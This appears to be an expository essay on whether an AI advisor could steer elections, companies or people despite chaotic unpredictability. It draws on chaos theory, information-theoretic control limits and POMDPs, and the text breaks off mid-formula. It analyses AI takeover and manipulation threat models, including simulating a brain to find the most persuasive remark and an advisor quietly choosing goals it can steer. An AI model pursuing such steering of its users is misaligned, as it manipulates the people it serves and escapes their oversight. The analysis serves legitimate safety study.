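# How Limited Observation and Delayed Feedback Constrain an AI Advisor's Power to Steer Events

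## The unpredictability objection and the reply from feedback

An AI advisor affects the world by telling people things. Someone asks it about an illness, a contract or a city council campaign, then decides whether to act on the answer. People who study the risks of very capable AI have argued for years about whether such a system, with no hands, money or machines of its own, could steer events. Steering here means making a chosen outcome more likely than it would have been without the advice. An advisor whose suggestions raise a candidate's chances from 50 to 55 per cent has steered the election, even if the candidate loses.

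The unpredictability objection is that social events are too sensitive to small causes for any AI, however capable, to steer them far ahead. The usual answer, the feedback reply, is that an agent can steer what it cannot predict by observing often and correcting as it goes. A driver cannot foresee every gust, roadwork or passing lorry on a long journey, but can still reach the destination by watching the road and adjusting. An advisor that knows only what its users type may have no comparable view of the events it is trying to steer.

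The unpredictability objection is easiest to make against a story about an AI that its makers keep confined. In the version in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the AI makes one remark to the person talking to it. The remark slightly changes the tone of voice this person uses with the next person. That starts a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with somebody building the factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thinks chaos theory makes such a plan ridiculous, because the chain will at some point involve something whose future nobody can predict. The group adds that few people base their worries about AI on this story. The more interesting question is how far the objection applies to other worries about AI.

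### Why better measurement buys so little foresight

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) state the objection in its most general form. They begin with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body could calculate the whole future. If so, more intelligence should always bring more foresight, and more foresight more power. Heninger and Johnson assume a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to every weaker system.

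The limit they find comes from chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical states soon lead to very different futures. Philosophers and physicists call this sensitive dependence. A system's state is the set of facts about it at a given moment that affect what happens next. For a ball on a table, these are its position and velocity; for the atmosphere, they are the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) repeats the popular image of sensitive dependence, a butterfly in Argentina whose wings cause a tornado in Texas three weeks later.

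The argument depends on the speed of the divergence. Small errors and disturbances in a chaotic system grow exponentially, and the time they take to double in size is called the doubling time. An initial error e₀ grows to about e₀ × 2^(t/T) after a time t, where T is the doubling time. A forecast therefore stays useful for a time of about T × log₂(E/e₀), where E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Because this time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, halving that error extends the forecast by only one doubling time, however difficult the halving was.

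Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown 32-fold, which takes ten days. Instruments twice as accurate would extend the forecast to twelve days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it to about thirty. Heninger and Johnson write that real simulations of the atmosphere have improved steadily over short ranges, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

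A forecaster also cannot reduce the initial error to zero. Instruments have finite precision, calculations round numbers, theories hold only approximately, and no system is perfectly isolated from its surroundings. Even better methods could not remove all the error, because heat and quantum mechanics set a lower limit on it.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) illustrates the point with a pinball machine. He simplifies the machine to three round disks at the corners of a triangle, on a flat, frictionless board, with a ball that loses no energy when it hits them. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine, with its slope and bumpers, would be even harder to predict.

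Two balls travel toward a disk of radius R on nearly the same path, a tiny distance d₀ apart. Because the disk's surface is curved, they strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, which differ by an angle of at least d₀/R. Each ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the collision doubles this difference, and the two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d₀/R. The balls then travel a distance of at least L to the next disk, where they are at least (2L/R) × d₀ apart.

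Heninger puts R at 2 centimetres and L at 5 centimetres. The factor 2L/R is then 5, so each bounce makes the gap at least five times wider. A gap that starts about as wide as an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, grows by a factor of at least 5 to the power 12 after 12 bounces. It is then at least 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk, and one ball hits the next disk squarely while the other misses it. Nobody can place a ball more accurately than an atom's width and still know where it will go, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

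By the same arithmetic, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, adds eight or nine bounces.

This result about prediction is hard to fault, given the assumptions. But it concerns a ball that nobody touches after the launch, and the feedback reply starts from that fact.

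### From pinballs to people

It is much less clear whether societies resemble the three disks, as the objectors acknowledge. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at scales from single neurons to societies and finds a mixture of chaotic and regular behavior at nearly every one. Single neurons can fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically, depending on conditions. The smell-sensing part of a rabbit's brain is chaotic at rest and falls into a regular pattern when the rabbit meets a familiar smell. Recordings from the whole human brain are ambiguous, except during epileptic seizures, when they are clearly chaotic. The evidence for society is thin. Traffic flow can vary chaotically. Financial markets may too, although traders who found a pattern would trade on it until it disappeared. AI Impacts leaves it to historians to judge whether one person can change the course of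 history.

So the step from physics to politics rests more on analogy than on measurement, since nobody has calculated how quickly small errors grow in a parliament, as Heninger did for the three disks. The step may still be right, because wars, elections and companies involve many people reacting to one another, and small accidents sometimes have large effects.

Heninger and Johnson also infer that if people are partly unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over them. One way to manipulate somebody would be to simulate their brain exactly, try thousands of remarks on the simulation, and then use whichever worked best. But AI Impacts estimates that chaos in neurons makes prediction fail in under a second, so the simulation would stop matching the real person almost at once.

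That conclusion doesn't rule out persuasion. Salespeople, preachers and confidence tricksters persuade people without simulating their brains, using rough knowledge of what people tend to do. AI Impacts grants that much human behaviour is predictable, and that rules of thumb may predict it better than any detailed brain model over periods longer than a second. The group suspects that the ceiling on persuasion is fairly low. It suggests checking this by looking at the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed on one another, but it had not done so.

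Heninger and Johnson also concede that it is often possible to predict a chaotic system's statistics even when nobody can predict its particular behavior. Next month's weather can't be predicted in detail, but July will be warmer than January. An agent that wants to shift the odds needs to predict only the statistics. For example, a city that lowers its speed limit can expect fewer crashes without knowing which ones the change will prevent. Heninger and Johnson point out that this kind of prediction fails in some systems, where the statistics themselves drift unpredictably or depend on how the system began. Social life may well include both systems with predictable statistics and systems without them.

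The computer scientists Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They assume that AI systems far better than humans in many fields will exist, but argue that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the forecasting horizon lengthens. Over a short horizon, a sophisticated model beats a simple one by a wide margin. As the horizon grows, everyone's errors grow, until the sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite weather and economic forecasting as examples. They also cite Philip Tetlock, who studies how well people forecast political events and advises forecasters to focus on questions of middling difficulty, because some questions are so regular that a simple rule answers them and others are so unpredictable that no method helps.

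Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that jobs with long horizons reward raw cognitive skill less than jobs with short ones. The figures are consistent with this, but also with other explanations. AI Impacts observes that a company may have to trade intelligence against charisma when it picks a chief executive, which would produce the same pattern. The group averages also differ by only about 0.6 standard deviations, so they are limited evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

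AI Impacts also corrects the claim itself. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but it does not make the best possible performance easy to reach, since good rules of thumb can be very hard to find. A more capable AI would therefore keep some advantage over long horizons, though a smaller one than might be expected. AI Impacts also doubts Barak and Edelman's further view that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay raised the separate objection that an AI trying to outmanoeuvre people would need to find only one long-range strategy that worked, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no worthwhile one exists.

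### Steering without foresight

All of these arguments assume that power over events comes from predicting them. This assumption is most explicit in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), an earlier critique of the superintelligence scenario. Benthall argued that rewriting itself could make an AI overwhelmingly powerful only if it rapidly improved the AI's predictions. He then used a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to show that rewriting alone improves predictions only so far.

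Critics of the pinball example reject the assumption, and their best evidence is how experts play the game. Expert players can keep a ball in play for an extremely long time without foreseeing twelve bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger describes this style of play at the end of his essay and takes it as support for his view, because the experts score mainly by keeping the ball out of the region where it is unpredictable. His critics take the same fact to show that unpredictability among the disks does not limit players to low scores. The critics are right on this narrow point, because Heninger's proof that nobody can foresee the ball's path among the disks does not show that nobody can play pinball consistently well.

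Engineers call this the difference between open-loop and closed-loop control. Open-loop control means following a plan fixed in advance without observing the results, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer that runs even in the rain. Closed-loop control, or feedback control, means observing the state and choosing each action accordingly, like a gardener who feels the soil before watering. Heninger's launched ball is open-loop because the player makes one choice and then watches. The boxed AI with its single remark is also open-loop, and open-loop control is especially poorly suited to a chain of consequences that runs through hundreds of people.

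Feedback stops small errors from compounding. Suppose someone can see the ball in the three-disk machine to within a millimetre and nudge it back onto its intended path after every bounce. The millimetre of error grows to 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the next nudge reduces it to a millimetre again. They can keep the ball on its path for hours without predicting where it would be twelve bounces on, because they correct the error after each bounce.

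Instability can even help a controller, because if a tiny disturbance has large effects, so does a tiny correction. A controller that knows the state of a sensitive system can move it a long way with very little force, and research on the control of chaos makes use of this. The critics' favourite examples come from machinery. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped device for nuclear fusion, magnets confine a gas so hot and turbulent that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone. The control systems are not especially sophisticated, but they are very fast. Robots with high-speed cameras keep a ball bouncing on a plate far longer than a calculation of error growth would suggest, by tilting the plate a little each time. A pendulum will balance upside down with no observation at all if a motor shakes its pivot quickly enough.

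The objectors do not deny this in principle. According to AI Impacts, one could control a chaotic system, people included, but the controller would have to push on it in the same way as the disturbances do, and faster than its Lyapunov time, so that each correction lands before the divergence has grown too large. The Lyapunov time measures how quickly errors multiply and is closely related to the doubling time. The group says people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust the inputs every day to control it.

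Both sides therefore agree that feedback can make an unpredictable system controllable, and roughly on what that requires. AI Impacts doubts that anyone could meet the requirement for a human brain in full detail, because the corrections would have to arrive more than once a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the head. That is surely correct, but it is mostly irrelevant to an advisor, which needs its user to do things like sign a lease or call a doctor and doesn't need to control individual neurons.

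### Whether the objection proves too much

A second reply does not depend on feedback. The objection is that plans require predictions, chaotic systems defeat prediction, and chaotic systems are everywhere, so no AI can plan very far. The same reasoning would imply that no human can plan very far either. But humans have built cathedrals over several generations, eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon, so the argument must contain an error.

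A more careful version of the objection is consistent with the Moon landings but very hard to support. It holds that humans succeed where the world is regular and have already found most of the regularities, so a cleverer agent would have little left to exploit. This is hard to reconcile with most people's expectation that science and technology still have a long way to go. Supporting it would also require ruling out every plan that works around a chaotic system or stabilizes it, and nobody has offered a way to do that.

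This reply succeeds against the claim that no AI could steer anything for long, but it has less force against Heninger and Johnson. They argue that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, while saying plainly that many other tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability and that intelligence remains useful in a chaotic world.

The reply also has a weakness, which is that the humans in its examples relied on feedback. The engineers of the Moon landings tracked the spacecraft and corrected its course on the way. The campaign against smallpox used reports of new outbreaks to decide where to send its teams. Humans have achieved long-range goals in an unpredictable world largely by observing what was happening and changing what they were doing. The history of human planning therefore provides little evidence about what an agent could achieve with far more intelligence but much less contact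 with events.

### An advisor at the pinball machine

Confined and connected advisors need separate treatment. A confined advisor, such as a chatbot with no tools, affects the world only through text that people read, and learns about the world only from what they tell it. A connected advisor also only gives advice, but it can read the web, files, accounts or sensors as well. The same chatbot becomes connected once a user gives it a search engine and access to a mailbox.

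A confined advisor playing pinball could neither see the board nor press the flipper buttons. A person at the machine would have to describe the ball, wait for an answer, read it, and press the button if the answer seemed sensible. The ball would be gone before the person finished the first sentence. A reader of Heninger's essay compared an AI that learns only from human writing to a pinball player who has to call out each flipper press to somebody else.

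The examples used in the feedback reply also support the rejoinder to it. The fusion device and the ball-bouncing robot observe and act within milliseconds. Their sensors measure the quantity that the controller needs, and the command reaches the magnet or the motor without anyone having to think it over. Without these advantages, the examples no longer support the reply. Even in the three-disk machine, control fails if corrections come half as often. A hand that corrects a 1-millimetre error at every bounce keeps it within 5 millimetres. If the hand corrects only at every second bounce, with the same precision and the same intelligence directing it, the error reaches 25 millimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball is lost.

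Slowness can also cause a loss of control outside physics. Sandberg (2018), discussing how technology speeds up processes, lists the inability to track fast change as one way people lose control of them. An advisor is also never the only one steering events. Rivals, regulators and spouses watch and respond too, and if they see sooner and act faster than the advisor, they can undo what it has set in motion with much less intelligence than it used.

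The rejoinder does not by itself restore the objection, because human affairs move more slowly than a pinball. Whether feedback is too slow depends on the doubling time of the thing being steered, and doubling times differ enormously. AI Impacts gives a characteristic time of less than a second for chaos in neurons, and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of rock beneath the Earth's crust, which drives earthquakes and volcanoes. Weekly advice would be useless for steering the neurons and far more frequent than necessary for the rock. A rumour may spread too fast for weekly conversations to keep up, but they can probably keep up with a change of career. None of the writers on either side offers a doubling time for a company, an election or a war, and without one, calling these things chaotic doesn't establish how often an advisor would have to look.

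The comparison with the flipper also overlooks that the person at the machine can see the ball. A good coach tells the player to catch the ball before aiming and leaves the timing to him. Some advice works the same way, and the person who carries it out supplies the feedback that the advisor lacks.

How far the feedback reply holds for an advisor therefore depends on facts about the advisor's situation that neither side of the original dispute examined. One is how much of the state it can observe when its evidence is a user's account, which may contain mistakes and omissions. Another is delay, both before the advisor learns of events and before its advice takes effect. It also matters whether the advisor remembers what it advised when the same user returns a month later to report the outcome.

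## How much information steering requires

A controller that corrects as it goes needs some information about the state each time it acts. For simple systems, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much it needs, and the amounts are surprisingly small. Even a system that nobody can predict for long may need only two or three bits per correction, which a single typed word could carry. This supports the feedback reply but doesn't settle the matter, because a long message can easily contain no information about what an advisor is trying to steer.

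### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures how surprising a message is in bits. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (Lozano-Durán and Arranz, 2022) defines the information in an event of probability p as −log₂ p. Someone who watches a fair coin land heads gains one bit, since −log₂(1/2) = 1. They gain no information from a coin that always lands heads, because they already know the result.

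Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the uncertain thing, and p(x) is the probability that it takes the value x. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Ten tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of ten bits. If a burglary has eight equally likely suspects, the culprit's identity has an entropy of three bits, and a detective could find the culprit with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list.

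Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. The formula is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks it equally likely that a supplier has shipped her order or forgotten it, which is one bit of uncertainty. She phones a warehouse clerk who is right nine times in ten. His answer leaves her 90 per cent sure, with about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it gave her about 0.53 bits of information. If he then talks about football for an hour, the mutual information stays the same because football is unrelated to her order.

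### What an observation is worth

Working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, used these quantities to find out what a controller gains by looking before it acts. Their theorem is short:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the system's state before the action, and C is the controller's state, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes from the system, and ΔH_open is the most a controller could remove without observing the state. I(X;C) is the information the controller has about X. Each bit of that information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond ΔH_open.

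Acting without observing can achieve a good deal if the action leads to the same result from every possible starting state. For example, a caretaker who locks every door at ten o'clock doesn't need to know which ones were open. But many actions change the state without reducing uncertainty about it, and some add uncertainty.

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, the controller can only rearrange states. A switch is at 0 or 1, and the controller wants it at 0. It can leave the switch alone or flip it, but it can't set it to 0 directly. If both positions are equally likely and the controller can't see the switch, neither action changes the odds, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that can see the switch leaves it alone at 0 and flips it at 1, so the switch always ends at 0. The controller has used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows.

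Touchette and Lloyd give the controller a faulty sensor in a longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the switch ends in the wrong position one time in ten. If the switch is equally likely to start in either position, the controller removes about 0.53 bits of entropy, which is exactly the amount of information the sensor's reading carries.

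However, the controller doesn't always benefit fully from the sensor's information. Suppose the switch is already at 0 nine times in ten. By the same formulas, the faulty sensor now provides about 0.21 bits of information about the switch's position. A controller that follows the sensor still leaves the switch in the wrong position one time in ten, the same error rate as leaving it alone. When the sensor reads 1, the true position is as likely to be 0 as 1, so no other way of using the reading does better. A user's report that is right 90 per cent of the time may likewise be useless to an advisor that was already 90 per cent sure.

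The two terms come from two steps in the proof. A controller with feedback first observes the system, which reduces its uncertainty from H(X) to H(X|C), a drop of I(X;C) on average. It then picks an action, which works on the remaining uncertainty exactly as a blind controller's would, so it can remove at most the open-loop maximum.

In the later paper, Touchette and Lloyd define the open-loop maximum over every possible starting distribution, including ones quite unlike the one the controller actually faces. They have to, because observing the system changes the distribution on which the controller acts.

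For example, suppose a dial has four equally likely positions, which is two bits of uncertainty, and two levers. Lever A moves the dial from 2 to 1 and leaves the other positions unchanged. Lever B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, but also from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever without looking at the dial removes only half a bit. Someone who first learns whether the dial is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), which is one bit, can always bring it to 1 by picking the right lever. That removes both bits, which is more than half a bit plus one. The theorem still holds because its maximum includes the case where the dial is known to be at 1 or 2, in which lever A can remove a whole bit.

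So information can turn a weak action into a strong one. A drug that cures one illness and worsens another is not much use to a doctor who can't tell the two apart, but it may be very useful to a doctor who has a reliable test.

The theorem concerns entropy, though, which isn't quite the same as steering. Touchette and Lloyd note that control takes more than limiting entropy, since a system can settle reliably into a state that nobody wanted. Making a chosen outcome more likely can even raise the entropy. If an advisor lifts a candidate's chances from 30 to 50 per cent, the uncertainty about the result increases from 0.88 bits to one bit. Lifting them from 50 to 55 per cent reduces it by less than a hundredth of a bit. The theorem is most useful for ambitious steering, where an agent tries to hold events close to a chosen path for a long time.

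### Holding a chaotic system in place

Touchette and Lloyd also apply their theorem to chaos, using a formula called the logistic map. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number in a sequence:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

For many values of r just below 4, the sequence jumps about chaotically. It would stay at a certain point forever if it landed there exactly, but any small error grows and moves it away.

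Ott, Grebogi and Yorke devised a method that keeps the sequence near that point. Whenever x comes close, the controller changes r slightly, in proportion to the distance between x and the target. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's simulations, r was 3.7825 and the target was about 0.7355. After they switched the controller on at step 50, x stayed near the target until they switched it off at step 150, when x immediately began to jump around again.

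Every setting of r that this controller can use makes errors grow, at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If the controller knows only that x lies in a small interval, that interval becomes 2^λ times as wide at each step, on average. A blind controller does best by using the setting with the smallest exponent, λ_min, but even that adds λ_min bits of entropy per step. By the theorem, a controller has to gain at least λ_min bits of information per step to keep its uncertainty from growing.

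In the simulation above, the exponent was about 0.59 bits per step, so an interval of uncertainty grew by about half at each step. A controller holding x within an interval 0.01 wide would have to measure it to within about 0.0066, which is fairly crude. But a forecaster who knew x to within a millionth at the start and never measured it again would lose track of it after about 34 steps.

Touchette and Lloyd checked the limit by simulating about 10,000 trajectories around each of four target points. The controller never beat the limit. It came close when its sensor only rounded x off, but did noticeably worse when the sensor added random noise, because the noise sometimes led to the wrong correction.

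### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers have a sharper result for linear systems, in which an error is multiplied by a fixed factor a at each step. Suppose the controller knows the error only to within some interval. During one step, the interval becomes |a| times as wide. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so the controller can use it to learn which of 2^R equal slices of the interval contains the error. The new interval is therefore |a|/2^R times as wide as the old one. It shrinks only if 2^R is greater than |a|, so R must be greater than log₂|a|.

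A system with several variables has several such factors, one for each of its basic directions of movement. Mathematicians call them eigenvalues. Errors grow along the directions whose eigenvalues are greater than 1 in size, and these are the unstable ones. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilize the system only if the channel that brings it information carries more than

Σ log₂|a| bits per step,

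where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues a. Errors in the stable directions die out by themselves and add nothing to the sum.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) attributes general versions of the theorem for systems without noise to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans and to Sahai and Mitter. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the rate needed to keep the average squared error finite does not depend on the noise, although the rate needed to keep it below a chosen level does.

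The formula has no term for the controller's intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, a controller cannot stabilize an unstable linear system if it receives too few bits, because the missing bits describe disturbances and details of the state that it cannot learn any other way. To that extent, Heninger and Johnson were right that there is a limit to what intelligence can achieve in an unstable world. But that limit depends on how much the controller can observe as events unfold, while their argument was about how far ahead it can predict.

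A demanding target can require much more information than the formula gives. *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems* (Rungger and Zamani, 2017) describes a system whose error halves at each step, so the sum is zero. But an outside disturbance also pushes the state by up to 3 units in either direction at every step. The controller can push back by at most 1 unit and has to keep the state between −4 and 4.

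If the state is at 4, it falls to 2 by itself, but the disturbance may then carry it to 5, so the controller has to push it down by a full unit. At −4, the controller has to push it up by the same amount. It therefore has to know at every step which side of zero the state is on, and Rungger and Zamani prove that one bit per step is the smallest rate that works. Many social systems may also be stable on their own but face large shocks with little room for error. For example, a household with no savings can have a steady income and still need to know each week whether the car has broken down.

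### From pinballs to people

In Heninger's three-disk pinball machine, each bounce multiplies an error by at least five. Log₂ 5 is about 2.3, so keeping the ball on course takes at least 2.3 bits of information per bounce for this one unstable direction.

If errors grew exactly fivefold between bounces, a three-bit message after each bounce would be enough to keep the ball near its intended path. Suppose the player knows the ball's distance from that path to within 2 millimetres. By the next bounce this uncertainty has grown to 10 millimetres. With three bits, the player can learn which eighth of that range the ball is in, which reduces the uncertainty to 1.25 millimetres, and then nudge the ball back near its path. With only two bits, the player would learn which quarter it is in, so the uncertainty would be 2.5 millimetres and would keep growing by a quarter at every bounce. After 12 bounces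 it would be nearly 3 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk.

Prediction takes about as many bits as control. Errors grow at least 5¹²-fold over 12 bounces, so a forecaster predicting the ball's final position to within a millimetre must measure its starting position with about 28 more bits of precision than that. A controller that corrects the ball 12 times also needs about 28 bits, but it gets them a few at a time, and no single measurement has to be much finer than a millimetre. Quantum mechanics rules out a measurement as fine as the forecaster's but allows the controller's, provided each one arrives before the next bounce.

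The same arithmetic applies to slower processes. Suppose that errors in some social variable, such as support for a strike among the workers at a factory, double every five days. Keeping track of it takes 0.2 bits a day, or one well-chosen yes-or-no answer every five days. A hundred independent variables with the same doubling time would take 20 bits a day. Kawan and Delvenne (2014) justify this addition in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, which shows that when a linear system consists of separate controllable parts, each part needs its own minimum rate, and extra information for one part can't make up for a shortage in another.

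Sending twenty bits a day takes only two words from a list of 2,000 equally likely words, since each carries about 11 bits. Ordinary sentences carry fewer bits per word, because a reader can guess many of the words in advance, but people write to chatbots in paragraphs. In general, the number of bits needed per day is the number of unstable variables divided by their doubling time in days. Even 10,000 variables that doubled daily would need only about 900 words a day from the list.

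Channel capacity becomes a serious limit only for systems that are both very fast and very large. If errors doubled every second, controlling a single variable would require 86,400 bits a day, or nearly 8,000 words from the list. Chaos in neurons is even faster, and a brain has billions of them, so no text channel could carry enough information to control a brain neuron by neuron. The number of words rarely limits an advisor's ability to steer a career, a company or a local election.

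To steer events, an advisor needs text that is informative about the right variables and arrives in time. A founder may write 2,000 words a day to an advisor about quarrels with her partner while the company runs out of money. She sends a lot of text, but the mutual information between her messages and the bank balance may be close to zero. How much users' reports convey is an empirical question about people and can't be settled by a theorem.

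*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) explains that when a controller measures the same system repeatedly, only the new information in each measurement reduces the entropy further. If three employees tell an advisor that a rival firm is about to collapse, and all three heard it from the same salesman, the second and third reports add almost nothing.

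Steering also depends on how much information gets from the advisor to the world. Kawan and Delvenne point out that the bottleneck can lie between the sensor and the controller or between the controller and the device that acts. For an advisor, the second link runs through the user. An advisor may know a great deal and write a detailed plan, but if the user takes away only "be firmer with them", very little of the advisor's information can affect events.

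### Keeping a system inside a region

The calculations so far assume that the goal is to hold a system on a particular path. People often have less exact goals. A restaurant owner wants to stay in business and doesn't much care how many customers come on a given Tuesday. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, studied goals of this kind, in which a controller has to keep a chaotic system inside a region but can let it move anywhere within that region.

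In the logistic map, holding x near 0.7355 takes a steady supply of information, but keeping it between 0 and 1 takes none. For any r up to 4, the formula turns every number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range, so x stays there even though the sequence is no easier to predict.

Kawan's main result makes this precise for a certain class of chaotic systems. The information needed per step is at least the total instability minus the part that only moves the system about inside the region. The total instability is the sum of the rates at which errors grow in the unstable directions. A controller has to deal with the remainder, which would push the system out of the region.

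In a simple example of this subtraction, a motion stretches a region to three times its length at each step and then folds it, so that two thirds of it lands back inside the region, in two layers, and one third lands outside. The stretching gives a total instability of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per step, and the two layers account for log₂ 2, or one bit. The difference, about 0.58 bits per step, matches the rate of escape without a controller, since a third of the remaining starting points leave at every step. Mathematicians call this kind of motion a horseshoe, and Kawan's worked example is also one.

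At one extreme, the system has an attractor inside the region. An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into by itself and returns to after small disturbances. Once the system is close enough to the attractor, the controller needs no more information to keep it in the region, even if the motion on the attractor is chaotic. The controller may still need some information to get the system there, but it needs this only once, so the average amount per unit of time approaches zero over a long period. An advisor that is free to choose its goals could look for ones whose regions contain an attractor.

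At the other extreme, such as when the goal is to follow a single repeating cycle, none of the instability stays inside the region. The controller then has to counteract all of it, and Kawan's formula gives the same kind of sum as the data-rate theorem.

Kawan proves that his lower bound is exact at these two extremes, under some further conditions. Between them, the true requirement may be higher than the bound, and he has no general method for reaching it. He observes that a controller that forces every starting state onto one particular trajectory would use too much information. A good method would have to keep the system near the right set of states while letting different starting points take different routes.

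Many human advisors work roughly this way. A financial advisor who tells a client to keep six months' expenses in the bank needs to hear from the client only when the balance gets low. She doesn't have to know what the client will buy in March.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results assume that somebody knows how the system works. The controller in the data-rate theorem knows the factor by which errors grow and the effect of each correction. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives separate limits for systems whose factors the controller knows only roughly. Touchette and Lloyd do not analyze controllers that remember, learn and adapt, which they leave to future work. An advisor to a political campaign would have to learn both what is happening and how the electorate responds from the same few messages, so it would probably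 need more information than a controller that already knew how the electorate responds.

The theorems also assume that someone sends the right information. In the pinball example, somebody has to see the ball, know which eighth of the range matters, and send the three bits that identify it. Chatbot users seldom know which facts would help the chatbot most. An advisor can partly make up for this by asking good questions, if the user can find out the answers.

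Adequate means of acting matter as much as information. Touchette and Lloyd define control loss as the uncertainty about the result that remains even when the controller knows the state and has chosen its action. Suppose the controller in their one-bit example sees the switch perfectly but has to tell a person what to do, and the person does the opposite one time in five. The switch then ends in the wrong position equally often, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Better observation can't reduce that uncertainty. The only remedy is a more reliable person, or a plan in which the person's mistakes do less harm.

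Kawan and Delvenne assume that messages arrive without delay, and they note that their figures would no longer be tight otherwise. For unreliable channels, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* replaces ordinary capacity with a stricter measure, which requires the reliability of the messages to keep up with the growth of the errors. An average of 20 bits a day is therefore not enough by itself if some of the bits are wrong or arrive after the strike vote.

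In a linear system, the same methods cover keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that these are fundamentally different problems in a nonlinear system, which a society surely is. Average growth rates can also mislead. In the logistic map at r = 3.7825, errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average across the whole range, but by about 1.78 very close to the target, where the data-rate theorem would require 0.83 bits per step instead of 0.59. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that such a growth rate is not automatically the threshold for a nonlinear system, and uses the data-rate theorem only as motivation.

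Kawan's result needs the stronger assumption that the system moves on a uniformly hyperbolic set. At every point of such a set, errors grow in some directions and shrink in all the others, at rates that never fade toward zero. Kawan says that this assumption is hard to check in concrete cases and that most systems don't satisfy it. He also advises readers to take his results mainly as theory, so they are unlikely to help calculate, for example, how much information per week it takes to keep a government in office.

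Still, most of these gaps leave the advisor worse off than the controller in the theorems. If a controller that knows the dynamics, receives perfectly chosen messages and acts without error still needs 20 bits a day to hold a system on a given path, then an advisor with none of these advantages needs at least as many. The theorems thus give necessary conditions. They can show that an advisor receives too little information to do what somebody fears or hopes it will do, but not that it receives enough. They also don't measure any actual society. The figure of 0.2 bits a day follows from an assumed doubling time of five days.

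## What an advisor learns from users and other sources

The results on control assume that somebody sends the controller the right few bits at each step. A confined advisor relies on its users for these bits, and users write things like "it's all going fine". The value of that message depends largely on how often the same person would write it if things were going badly, which the advisor can't see.

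### Keeping track of a hidden state

An agent faces partial observability when its observations don't settle what the state is. The standard model of its problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought it from operations research to AI in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It has six parts:

- S, the states that the world can be in;
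- A, the actions open to the agent;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the reward that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the observations that the agent can make;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and ending up in state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on anything earlier.

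Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the problem with a robot navigating a large office building. It sometimes moves too far or not at all, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would leave out the other possibilities. The robot therefore keeps a belief state, the probability it assigns to each possible state given everything it has observed and done.

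After every action a and observation o, the agent replaces its old belief state b with a new one, b′:

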